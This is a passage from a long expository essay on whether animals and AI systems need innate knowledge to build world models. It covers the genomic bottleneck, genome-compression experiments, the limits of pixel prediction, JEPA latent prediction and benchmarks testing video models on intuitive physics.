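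The result weakens Spelke's claim that a learner must already be able to single out objects in order to learn about them. The transformers had no such ability and still learned to recognise an object from new angles. The result also suggests why continuity might be easier to learn than it looks. Objects are usually close to where they were a moment ago, so a learner that compares successive moments constantly gets evidence of continuity. But recognising an object from the side is a different ability from expecting it to be behind a screen. Pandey and colleagues did not raise networks in the teleporting world. A network that learns whatever is predictable would presumably learn that objects change screens, which the chicks failed to learn.

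Learning can also begin before birth. While the eyes are still developing, the retina produces spontaneous waves of activity, in patches that hold together and drift along connected paths. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained small transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of such waves, with settings taken from recordings of chicks. Although the networks had never seen an object, their early layers became sensitive to the orientation of edges, and their later layers began to group new objects by shape instead of colour. Later layers also drew on larger areas of the image than early ones. Neuroscientists find all three features in the visual systems of newborn animals, and none was present in the networks before training.

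An animal can therefore be born with structure that isn't written in its genes. Pandey, Wood and Wood see this as support for the view that brains get their organisation by adapting to experience and not from genetic instructions. It seems more accurate to say that the instructions can be much shorter. Genes have to build a retina that produces the right sort of waves, and the waves then serve as training data. Spelke, who has a similar idea about core knowledge, points to activity in fetal mice that resembles the flow of images across the eye of a walking animal. She speculates that other prenatal activity simulates solid objects moving and colliding. Nobody has yet found this second kind of activity, but finding it would answer Moore and Lewkowicz's complaint that the core knowledge theory doesn't explain how such knowledge develops.

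### Zador's argument and the genome arithmetic

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome, and that no learning algorithm could work fast enough to replace this inheritance. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

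Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to a more capable adult, for instance when the surroundings change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit an interest in trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are.

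His examples are better evidence that animals inherit behaviour than that they inherit world models. A deer mouse can dig the right tunnel without knowing what would happen if it dug a different one. Like Brooks's robots, it can do a fixed task with fixed reactions. An inherited ability is evidence for the second premise only if an animal can use it for many different goals, as it can use depth perception or the expectation that hidden objects persist.

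Whatever an animal inherits has to fit into its genome, and Zador worked out roughly how tight the fit is for humans. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits:

$$3\times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6\times 10^{9}\ \text{bits},$$

or about three-quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection goes, a list has to pick out one neuron in 10¹¹, and this takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list would need

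$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. (Zador rounds this up to "at least six orders of magnitude". A later paper he co-wrote gives five to six, using rounder figures for the cortex alone.) The worm *C. elegans* does not have this mismatch. A table of all possible connections among its 302 neurons takes up about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold up to 200 million.

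The human genome thus cannot contain a wiring diagram of the brain, so it must contain rules for growing the brain. A short rule can cover any number of neurons. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit on the genome the genomic bottleneck and suspects it is useful, because short rules are more likely to be general. The human genome could apparently have been longer if that had helped, since one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large.

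The calculation shows that genes cannot specify an adult's detailed knowledge of kitchens, streets and acquaintances, which is stored in the strengths of vast numbers of connections between neurons. It leaves open whether they can specify a few principles. One per cent of the genome is 60 million bits, and a computer program that moves solid objects around a simple scene can be smaller than that. The difficulty is expressing Spelke's principles as rules for growing neurons. Her list is at least suited to a genome of limited capacity, because it is short and contains only what has always been true of objects.

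### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules could encode a real skill. Their first task was recognizing handwritten digits. The "brain" was an ordinary network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, for a total of 636,010 parameters. The "genome" was a set of much smaller networks with a total of 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the brain.

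Each unit in the large network has a ten-bit label, which stands in for the chemical markers that help growing neurons find their partners. A small network, which serves as the genome, takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers run it on every pair to fill in the large network. The genome is too small to store hundreds of thousands of strengths separately, so it has to capture regularities in them.

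The researchers started with a randomly wired large network and trained it briefly on 10,000 images. They then trained the small networks to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as their few parameters allowed. The small networks were used to generate a new large network, which the researchers trained briefly on digits, and they repeated this cycle for 500 generations.

A large network generated at the end of this process recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own. A randomly wired network starts at 10% and reaches about 98% after about 20 passes through the training images. With a genome of only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still scored 79% before training. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths among the connections, performance fell to chance, so the network's accuracy depended on which connections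 had which strengths.

Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that a network compressed in this way would also be a better starting point for related tasks. But when trained on pictures of clothing in the same format, the network with wiring inherited from the digit task learned somewhat more slowly than a randomly wired one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected that the digit task is too simple to require a genome that encodes anything general about images.

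Harder tasks gave better results. After 92-fold compression, a nine-layer network for classifying colour photographs scored 76% before any training of its own, compared with 89% after full training. When the researchers moved on to photographs of house numbers, the compressed version was as good a starting point as a full copy of the trained network, and a better one when they passed on only its first two layers. Passing on the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The inheritance helped where it applied to images in general, rather than to the original categories, such as cats and aeroplanes.

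The team also trained networks to control a simulated cheetah that earns reward by running. With ordinary networks, the cheetah often learned to tumble forward or slide on its back, while with networks built from a genome it ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the cheetah ran badly at first with the genome-built networks but recovered after several hundred attempts, much sooner than with full copies of networks trained without a genome. The genome was only about five times smaller than the network it encoded.

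The experiment shows that wiring rules can carry ability, but it does not model how evolution found such rules. Each generation's learning went directly back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The compression of a few hundred times is also far below the factor of 600,000 for a human brain, though the researchers point out that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A more important limitation for the second premise is that the networks inherited skills rather than a world model. Neither a digit recogniser nor a running reflex predicts what would happen if one acted differently, so it remains to be shown that a world model could be compressed into a genome in the same way.

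### Knowledge, or a way of acquiring it

If the genome holds rules rather than a finished model, those rules could set up circuits that already encode facts about the world, as Spelke believes. They could instead set up a good learning algorithm and some drives, and leave the animal to learn the facts.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the second reading in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay mainly about building artificial general intelligence. He compares the genome to the code for training a game-playing program. A lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained program. In his view, the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, runs one general algorithm that builds a predictive world model from sensory input. Other parts of the brain calculate rewards and provide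 instincts, such as a reaction to big hairy spiders. The genome contains hardly any facts about the world, just as the code of a learning program contains hardly any facts about the game. Byrnes also cites the language model GPT-3 as evidence that a simple learning algorithm can learn a common-sense world model directly.

The networks trained on the chicks' visual input and the genome arithmetic both fit his reading well, but the results from chicks raised seeing objects teleport do not. A general learner given thousands of examples of a simple rule should have learned it. Wood and colleagues speculate that the chicks' expectation formed during an early critical period, after which the brain stopped revising it. Chicks could still learn object permanence this way, but only if they learn it in the egg from the retina's own activity. In that case, evolution has in effect chosen both what they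 learn and when they learn it.

The two readings are also closer than they seem. Byrnes says learning algorithms rely on simple principles, including that things tend to be localised in time and space and are often made of other things. These are claims about the world, and the first is close to Spelke's principles of cohesion and continuity. Zador's position is between the two readings. He describes how young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells in the hippocampus that each respond to one place. Rats are born with the tendency to make these maps but learn their contents, and they make a new map for each new environment.

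Something similar may hold for objects. Spelke reports that newborn infants perceive a partly hidden rod as a single object only when it moves in rapid jumps, which suggests that the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure beneath the cortex, does this processing. This is compatible with Byrnes's scheme, which assigns only the general learning algorithm to the neocortex. A crude inherited sense of what counts as an object could direct an infant's eyes to the right parts of a scene, and the cortex could then learn how cups behave near the edges of tables.

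## Why prediction from raw sensory input can miss what matters

A network that learns by predicting video has no inherited sense of what counts as an object, and its training usually gives every pixel the same weight. The fourth premise is that this kind of prediction does not reliably produce a world model. The most serious theoretical argument for this premise concerns the training objective, and the other two rely on a proof about hidden variables and on the no-free-lunch theorem.

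### The overhang and the leaves

Suppose a camera records a box that sticks out over the edge of a table, with a tree moving in the window behind it. Each frame has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The network sees the frames so far and predicts the next one. The simplest loss is the average squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{65{,}536}\sum_{i=1}^{65{,}536}\left(\hat x_i - x_i\right)^2,$$

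where $x_i$ is the true brightness of pixel $i$ and $\hat x_i$ is the network's prediction.

The overhang, the part of the box beyond the edge, determines whether the box falls. Say it covers 200 pixels, or 0.3% of the frame, while the leaves cover 30%. An error of 0.5 at every overhang pixel adds 200 × 0.25 / 65,536, or about 0.0008, to the loss. An error of only 0.2 at every leaf pixel adds 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, about 16 times as much. Reducing the leaf error from 0.20 to 0.19 lowers the loss by 0.0012, more than predicting the overhang perfectly would. A network that can capture only some of the detail will therefore use its capacity on the leaves.

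Real photographs show the same conflict. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split small photographs into components and ranked these by how much of the variation in pixel brightness they explained. A classifier that saw only the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, identified 45% of the test images correctly, while one that saw only the bottom components, an overlapping set that explained 20%, identified 55%. For images without a background, largely the same features helped to redraw a picture and to recognise it. Low reconstruction error was also a poor guide to quality, since accuracy on a recognition task ranged from 50% to almost 90% among networks that redrew images equally well.

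The movement of leaves is at least partly unpredictable, so a network eventually stops gaining from trying to predict it. A distraction that moves predictably may be worse. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a test in which the encoding has room for four numbers, exactly enough for the real signal, and an irrelevant pattern keeps about nine-tenths of its value from one step to the next. The paper hypothesizes that a pixel predictor has to track the pattern because doing so lowers its error, and that this wastes capacity needed for the signal.

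The reply to all this is that capacity and training can grow. With enough of both, a network trained on squared error approaches the average of all the frames that could come next, and that average depends on the overhang. The overhang also matters more if the network has to predict further ahead. A second later the box is either on the table or on the floor. If the box covers 1,600 pixels, the two outcomes differ at 3,200. A network that ignores the overhang can do no better than draw a half-transparent box in both places. If the box is black and its surroundings are white, the error is 0.5 at each of those pixels, which adds 0.012 to the loss, as much as the leaves. (Modern video generators avoid the ghostly box by sampling one possible future, but their training still covers the whole frame, usually in compressed form.)

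Precarious boxes are rare, though. If one clip in a hundred contains one and every clip contains leaves, the average gain from understanding overhangs drops to 0.00012, a tenth of the gain from that small improvement in the leaves. The network would learn about overhangs, but late. Balestriero and LeCun similarly found that their networks first learned the components that explain most of the variation, and learned those most useful for perception last, if training went on long enough. They also note that masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden patches of an image, still improve after 1,600 passes through the training set. So the objection gives good reason to expect pixel prediction to be slow and unreliable, but no reason to think it must fail.

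### Different causes, identical pictures

A network might capture everything in a picture and still divide it into the wrong variables. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled observations alone cannot rule this out. The theorem assumes that each observation comes from several independent hidden factors, such as an object's position and the lighting. For any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets mix all the original factors together and produce the same observations with the same frequencies.

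Two variables are enough to see why. Let $h$ be the size of the overhang and $b$ the brightness of a lamp. Suppose they vary independently, and choose units in which each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{h+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{h-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows $u$ and $v$ can work out $h$ and $b$, so a world built from $u$ and $v$ could produce the same pictures equally often. No number of photographs is enough to tell which pair is the real one. But the pairs behave differently when something changes. If the overhang is 1 and someone turns the lamp up from 0 to 1, $u$ rises from 0.71 to 1.41 and $v$ falls from 0.71 to 0, although the box has not moved. A robot that had learned to treat high values of $u$ as a sign of danger would mistake the brighter lamp for increased danger.

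The example uses a bell curve for simplicity, but the theorem also covers other distributions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it holds even with infinite data. They had also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods designed to separate such factors. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

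Mixing the variables still preserves the information in them, however. In the example, $u + v$ equals $\sqrt 2\,h$, so a robot with a few labelled cases could learn to add the two numbers and recover the overhang. More complicated mixtures are harder to undo. But Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that separating the factors reduced the amount of data needed for later tasks, so mixing may be less of a problem in practice than the theorem suggests.

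More importantly, the theorem is about separate snapshots, and animals get much more than that. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, list several kinds of extra information that can make the hidden variables identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to harmless differences such as a change of units. The box and the lamp show how some of them work:

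- *Time.* If the overhang stays the same for minutes while the lamp flickers, $h$ is steady but $u$ and $v$ both flicker. A learner that looks for steady quantities will find $h$.
- *Actions.* If a robot pushes the box, $h$ changes and $b$ does not, while $u$ and $v$ both change. A learner that expects an action to disturb only a few things will prefer $h$ and $b$.
- *Several views.* A hand that feels the edge of the box in the dark gets information about $h$ and none about $b$. The overhang is therefore what touch and sight have in common.
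- *Labels.* A few pictures marked with the true overhang are enough to show which combination of $u$ and $v$ to use.

Researchers in causal representation learning study when evidence of this kind is enough to recover the variables that causes act on. They are especially interested in interventions, which are outside actions that directly change a chosen variable, because intervening on the lamp shows what depends on it. The theorem is thus a serious obstacle for a system that learns from unrelated photographs, a smaller one for a system that learns from video, and smaller still for one that can also push things and feel them.

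### No free lunch

Observing the world over time and acting on it help a learner only if it already expects the world to be fairly steady, or expects actions to have limited effects. These expectations are inductive biases, and some people take the no-free-lunch theorem to show that they must be very rich.

Suppose four boxes stick out over an edge by 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length. Each either stays or falls, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for which boxes fall. A learner sees that the first two stay and the third falls. Two of the sixteen rules fit these facts, and the fourth box stays under one and falls under the other. If all sixteen rules are equally likely, any guess about the fourth box is right half the time. The no free lunch theorem generalises this result. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that every learner scores exactly 50% on examples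 it has not seen, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes.

The no-free-lunch result depends on treating all rules as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about those it hasn't. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, with or without instincts, and an animal's inherited knowledge would be useless as soon as it met a new case. The result therefore doesn't show that general methods can't learn how the world works, or that animals must be born knowing it.

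The actual world is orderly, and a learner can take advantage of this without knowing the subject matter. One measure of order is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. "A box falls if more than half of it sticks out" is a short program. A rule under which the box at 60% falls and the box at 80% stays needs an extra clause, which makes the program longer. A learner that prefers short programs therefore predicts that the box at 80% will fall, although it knows nothing about boxes. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning from simple data, that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks already suit those problems well.

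The theorem shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias has to be about objects or gravity. The networks trained on what newborn chicks saw needed only a tendency to encode successive images similarly. A more specific bias might still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The theorem can't be used to estimate how much, because it averages over all possible worlds, including those unlike ours.

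### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

If the trouble with pixel prediction is that it grades the leaves, one remedy is to stop grading them. This is the idea behind latent prediction, in which a network predicts an abstract encoding of the next frame instead of the frame itself. The best-known design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. A version that includes actions, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, has two parts:

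$$z_t = f(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder $f$ turns the frame $o_t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$. The predictor $g$ takes that list and the action $a_t$ and estimates the list for the next frame. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the encoding of the frame that actually follows,

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

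In pixel prediction the target is fixed, so the leaves always count toward the error. Here the encoder also produces the target, so if it omits the leaves from every encoding, they cannot cause an error. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions that it predicts will lead to an encoding close to the goal's.

This freedom allows the encoder to give every frame the same list of numbers, which the predictor can repeat to bring the loss to zero. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it. One approach, the contrastive method, also trains the network on mismatched pairs so that their encodings move apart. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes this method as impractical when encodings are long. The alternative it presents, VICReg, keeps the variation of each number above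 a threshold and makes the numbers as independent of one another as possible.

Other designs train the two encoders differently. As *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) explains, the prediction error adjusts the encoder that processes the visible part of the input, but does not directly adjust the one that produces the target. The target encoder's parameters may instead be a slowly changing running average of the first encoder's. This often works, but Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have only a limited understanding of why. A designer can also freeze an already trained encoder, but is then stuck with whatever it encodes.

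Maes and colleagues replaced these methods with a single extra term in the loss, which pushes the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. The fit to that distribution is difficult to test directly, so the method projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a one-dimensional bell curve. Identical encodings would all fall on one point in every projection and receive a large penalty. The resulting network has 15 million parameters and learns from raw pixels in a few hours on one graphics processor.

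Preventing collapse ensures that the encodings vary, but they may not vary with the things that matter. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), training discards what the network cannot predict in the encoding. The overhang should survive this, because it is usually the same in successive frames. So should a shadow that creeps across the wall. But training may discard something important because it is hard to predict, such as whether the driver at a junction will pull out. LeCun's original design addresses this with an extra variable in the predictor that can take different values for different possible futures. The well-known image version, I-JEPA, left it out, and *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) puts it back.

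Theory also suggests that latent prediction is not always better. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed linear networks that have to separate useful features from irrelevant ones. They compared reconstruction with joint-embedding methods, which learn to give similar encodings to altered copies of the same image. The designer can help either method by altering the images in ways that resemble the irrelevant variation, which shows the network what to ignore. Joint embedding needed less of this help when the irrelevant features were strong, like the leaves, while reconstruction needed less when they were weak. Neither method could make up for badly chosen alterations with more data, although a network trained on labels could. In experiments with larger networks on increasingly corrupted photographs, a masked autoencoder lost 25% of its accuracy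 on average, while two joint-embedding networks lost between 10% and 13%.

Latent prediction also has the problem of the box and the lamp. *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes that one can stretch or mix an encoding by any reversible linear formula and keep the prediction loss at zero by adjusting the predictor to match. The bell-curve term removes most of this freedom. Klindt and colleagues proved that, with this term, a perfectly trained encoder recovers the true hidden variables, except for a possible rotation or reflection, if those variables are independent, follow bell curves and drift at random in a simple way.

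The proof relies on distortion making a variable less predictable. Suppose each variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a moment later. A quadratic distortion of it has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Training favours the highest correlation, so it selects the undistorted variables over the distorted ones. The encoder may still learn $u$ and $v$ instead of $h$ and $b$, because the change from one pair to the other is a rotation combined with a reflection. This doesn't harm a planner that only measures distances, since distances stay the same.

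Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, only bell-curved variables give this guarantee, and they tested what happens without them. They trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from bell curves, a linear formula based on the true angles explained 95% of the variation in the encoding. When the images came from an agent pursuing goals, such a formula never explained more than 50%. A linear formula in the other direction, from the encoding to the angles, could still recover each angle with a score of about 0.8 out of 1 at the best setting. The researchers attribute part of the problem to purposeful behaviour, which visits only a small part of the possible positions, and recommend collecting data through movement closer to random wandering.

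### LeCun's position

LeCun accepts much of the argument against current systems but rejects its pessimism about learning. In Meta AI's 2022 account of his views, he contrasts a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours with driving systems that need millions of labelled examples and simulated trials. He attributes the difference to background knowledge, which he thinks people and animals gain mainly by observation. This knowledge may be the basis of common sense. A driver has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. He therefore wants machines to learn from sensory input without predicting all of it. He also proposes stacking JEPAs, so that higher levels can predict further ahead in less detail. For example, one can predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch eggs, but not how the cook's hands will move.

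In LeCun's account, babies learn from watching the world that hidden objects still exist and, by about nine months, that unsupported objects fall. Spelke disagrees about hidden objects. The findings from chicks raised with teleporting objects are also a problem for LeCun's account, at least for chicks.

LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at a new company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued in July 2026 that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. AMI Labs calls the success of generative prediction on text astonishing, but says that camera images and other sensor data are continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next video frame. The company plans to build models that ignore unpredictable details and predict the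 effects of actions in an abstract representation. It raised $1.03 billion, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it is starting with fundamental research rather than a quick product. In related academic work, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a latent model that raised success on simulated tasks involving contact from 28.6% to 89.7%.

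Other researchers think LeCun goes too far in giving up on reconstruction. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, also want models that simulate the possibilities relevant to action, but they would tie the training loss to the observed data. This makes sense because a low latent loss doesn't guarantee that an encoding kept the overhang, since leaving things out can also lower the loss. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes a middle position, agreeing that reproducing every pixel perfectly should not be the goal but recommending reconstruction as a way to find out what an encoding has lost.

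LeCun's objection to pixel prediction and his case for latent prediction could each be wrong without the other being wrong. The objection would be much weaker if networks that predict pixels learned about overhangs from a realistic amount of video. If latent predictors still failed to learn about them, changing the training objective would not be enough, and the fourth premise would apply to far more methods than the one he criticises.

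## What models trained on video have learned about physical events

Luo and colleagues' flip test comes close to testing whether video generators have learned about overhangs. One of its 25 tasks shows a box near the edge of a desk. In one pair of frames, the box's centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first and 2.9 cm past it in the second. None of the eleven generators solved this pair, and six made the box fall both times. None solved any of the other simulated box pairs either.

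### How a generator scores below chance

The test has 300 pairs, half made in a physics simulator and half showing realistic scenes. Luo and colleagues gave each generator a single frame and text naming the possible outcomes, from which it produced one video. Two vision-language models then judged what happened in the video without being given the right answer. A frame counted as correct only if both judges identified the true outcome.

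A pair counts as solved only if both frames are right, so a generator that shows the same outcome twice always fails. A generator that does this for 80% of pairs and guesses which outcome goes with which frame in the rest would solve only 10%, whereas a coin flip for each frame would solve 25%. The generators showed the same outcome twice in 89% of the simulated pairs with clear videos and in 72% of the real ones.

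The comparison with a coin is slightly harsh on the generators, because they lose a pair when a video is unclear or the judges disagree. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the best generator overall, lost 38 of the 150 simulated pairs this way, but it solved only 8 of the other 112, or 7%. No generator solved more than 8 simulated pairs. Larger models, newer models and models trained specially for physics or robotics did little better than the rest.

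The scores were higher on real scenes, where Gemini Omni Flash solved 31.3% of pairs. When the generators showed different outcomes for the two simulated frames, they matched them to the correct frames 60 times and reversed them 42 times, which is not far from guessing. For real pairs, the counts were 307 and 55. Luo and colleagues suggest that real scenes contain familiar visual cues, such as a cup that visibly hangs over an edge. The generators therefore do use the first frame, but mostly when they could recognise the difference by its look.

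A generator could also solve a pair by changing its outcome whenever the picture changes at all. To check for this, the researchers made groups of four frames in which an object moves in equal steps and only the middle step crosses the tipping point. The generators changed their outcome about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one. The gap between the two rates ranged from −7 to +7 percentage points and was never clearly different from zero, while the vision-language model's gap was 46 points.

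The strictest test placed objects at 30 positions, from well on one side of the tipping point to well on the other. For all three generators tested, the share of videos showing the event barely changed across the 30 positions. A generator that had only put the tipping point in the wrong place would still have switched outcomes somewhere in that range.

### Reading the state and drawing the future

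A video generator can fail at predicting what will happen or at drawing it. When Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt, Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. The second figure comes from one judge instead of two, but that accounts for little of the rise, since using one judge would have raised the original score on real pairs by only about three points. So the generator can draw most of these outcomes but usually can't predict the correct one from the first frame. Drawing is a smaller problem, though the generator still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs when the prompt stated the outcome.

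The frame contained the information the model needed. On the real pairs, the vision-language model Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.3% when it answered in words and 93.3% as an agent that wrote code to measure the image before answering. Measurement helped most near the tipping point. On the frames closest to that point, the model without code was right only 38% of the time, and its mistakes tended to go one way in each task. For example, it expected 42 blocks to slide that stayed put. The measuring agent made three errors across the 480 frames of the 30-position test. Adding a physics simulator changed the answer in only 4 of 761 cases, so almost all the difficulty was in reading the physical state of the scene from the image.

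The failure is therefore specific to video generators as engineers currently train them, and isn't a limit of learning from images in general. But the comparison doesn't show that images alone would be enough, because Gemini also learned from text. The agent could combine its measurements with physics from that text, such as the rule that a box tips once its centre of mass passes the edge. The agent also took about ten minutes per frame.

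Only 59 of the 300 test frames called real come from filmed scenes with recorded outcomes. The others are edited photographs or synthetic stills, whose correct outcome follows from how the researchers made them. One of the judges agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 600 videos. Errors of this size make small differences between generators unreliable, but could not produce the gap between 31.3% and 87.3%.

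### Common outcomes and contrary evidence

In the 30-position test, the generators tended to produce one outcome for each task, whatever the frame showed. They may have learned which outcome is usual and produced it even when the frame showed evidence against it. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of conflict using simulated collisions between a ball and a movable pillar. The collision depends partly on the objects' bounciness and relative weights, which aren't visible beforehand.

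Each model received a demonstration of a collision, then saw half a second of a new scene, before any contact, and had to predict the next five seconds. For each new scene, the researchers computed what would happen under the demonstrated rule and under a rule common in training. The common rule appeared up to 16 times as often as the rare ones. In one example, the demonstration showed a rare rule, but the predictions of MaNGO, an existing method for adapting to new dynamics, drifted towards the outcome under the common rule.

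The researchers' own method separates the two influences. It gives each candidate rule a cost $E$ for how poorly it explains the demonstration, and chooses the rule with the lowest value of

$$E - \tau \log n,$$

where $n$ is how often the rule appeared in training and $\tau$ sets how much that counts. If $\tau$ is 1, a rule that was 16 times as common starts with an advantage of log 16, or about 2.8, which the demonstration has to outweigh. If $\tau$ is 0, it has no advantage. In the two-dimensional scenes, this method's average error was 0.09 metres, compared with 0.18 for MaNGO and more than 0.43 for the video generators Cosmos and Wan.

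The result is weaker evidence about video generators than the paper's title suggests. Unlike Cosmos and Wan, the other methods were trained on these scenes, and they received object positions from a separate network instead of having to predict video. Preferring a familiar rule to contrary evidence is also not always a defect. The chicks raised with teleporting objects did the same, and their expectation is correct everywhere outside the experiment.

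### Surprise at impossible events

A model that generates the wrong future frames might still detect that something impossible has happened. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with V-JEPA, a latent predictor for video, by adapting the violation-of-expectation method used with infants. V-JEPA predicts the encoding of the next few frames, and its "surprise" is the distance between this prediction and the encoding of the actual frames. It passes if its surprise is greater for an impossible version of an event than for a possible version of the same event.

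V-JEPA learned only from ordinary videos, without labels or examples from the tests. It scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed ones. Guessing gives 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two vision-language models that were asked which video was impossible. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge.

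The result is strong evidence that a network can learn something about objects by predicting raw video. That knowledge is uneven, though. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects need support (untrained networks scored 58%), 75% on gravity (55%) and 65% on continuity (55%). On solidity and collisions, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks.

On GRASP, V-JEPA looks somewhat like the learner that Spelke contrasted with infants, which relies on experience and learns about gravity before continuity. The comparison is loose because the tests for different principles are not equally hard, and the same network reached 86% on continuity in IntPhys. Still, it suggests that a network can learn some of what infants know without learning it the way they do.

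The scores also depend on how the models are tested. For each physical property, Garrido and colleagues gave each model the number of past frames that produced its best score. Because they did this for all the models, it doesn't explain V-JEPA's lead, but it makes the scores upper estimates. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP under a single fixed setting. A version trained further on video and on physical measurements over time scored 57.8%.

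*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with realistic lighting, cluttered scenes and moving cameras. Its 1,416 videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either bounces back or rolls straight on. Rolling on is possible only when the path is clear, and bouncing back only when the brick is there. A model that simply finds one movement easier to predict therefore gets half the comparisons right.

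People judged 96.4% of the main IntPhys 2 videos correctly. V-JEPA scored 53.8%, compared with 98.3% on the original IntPhys in the same study. Its successor V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5% and the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6%, each with the best of several settings. Part of the difficulty is memory, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2. Models that take in 16 frames at a time must skip frames to cover a long interval, which makes movement harder to follow. A model could therefore score low because it lost track of a hidden object, even if it had expectations about such objects.

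Prediction error may not measure surprise about physics at all. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on a simulated sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping gave the higher average error in both cases, even though it is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap. A sphere that fell through the solid platform therefore produced less error on average than one that landed on it. The error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether anything held it up.

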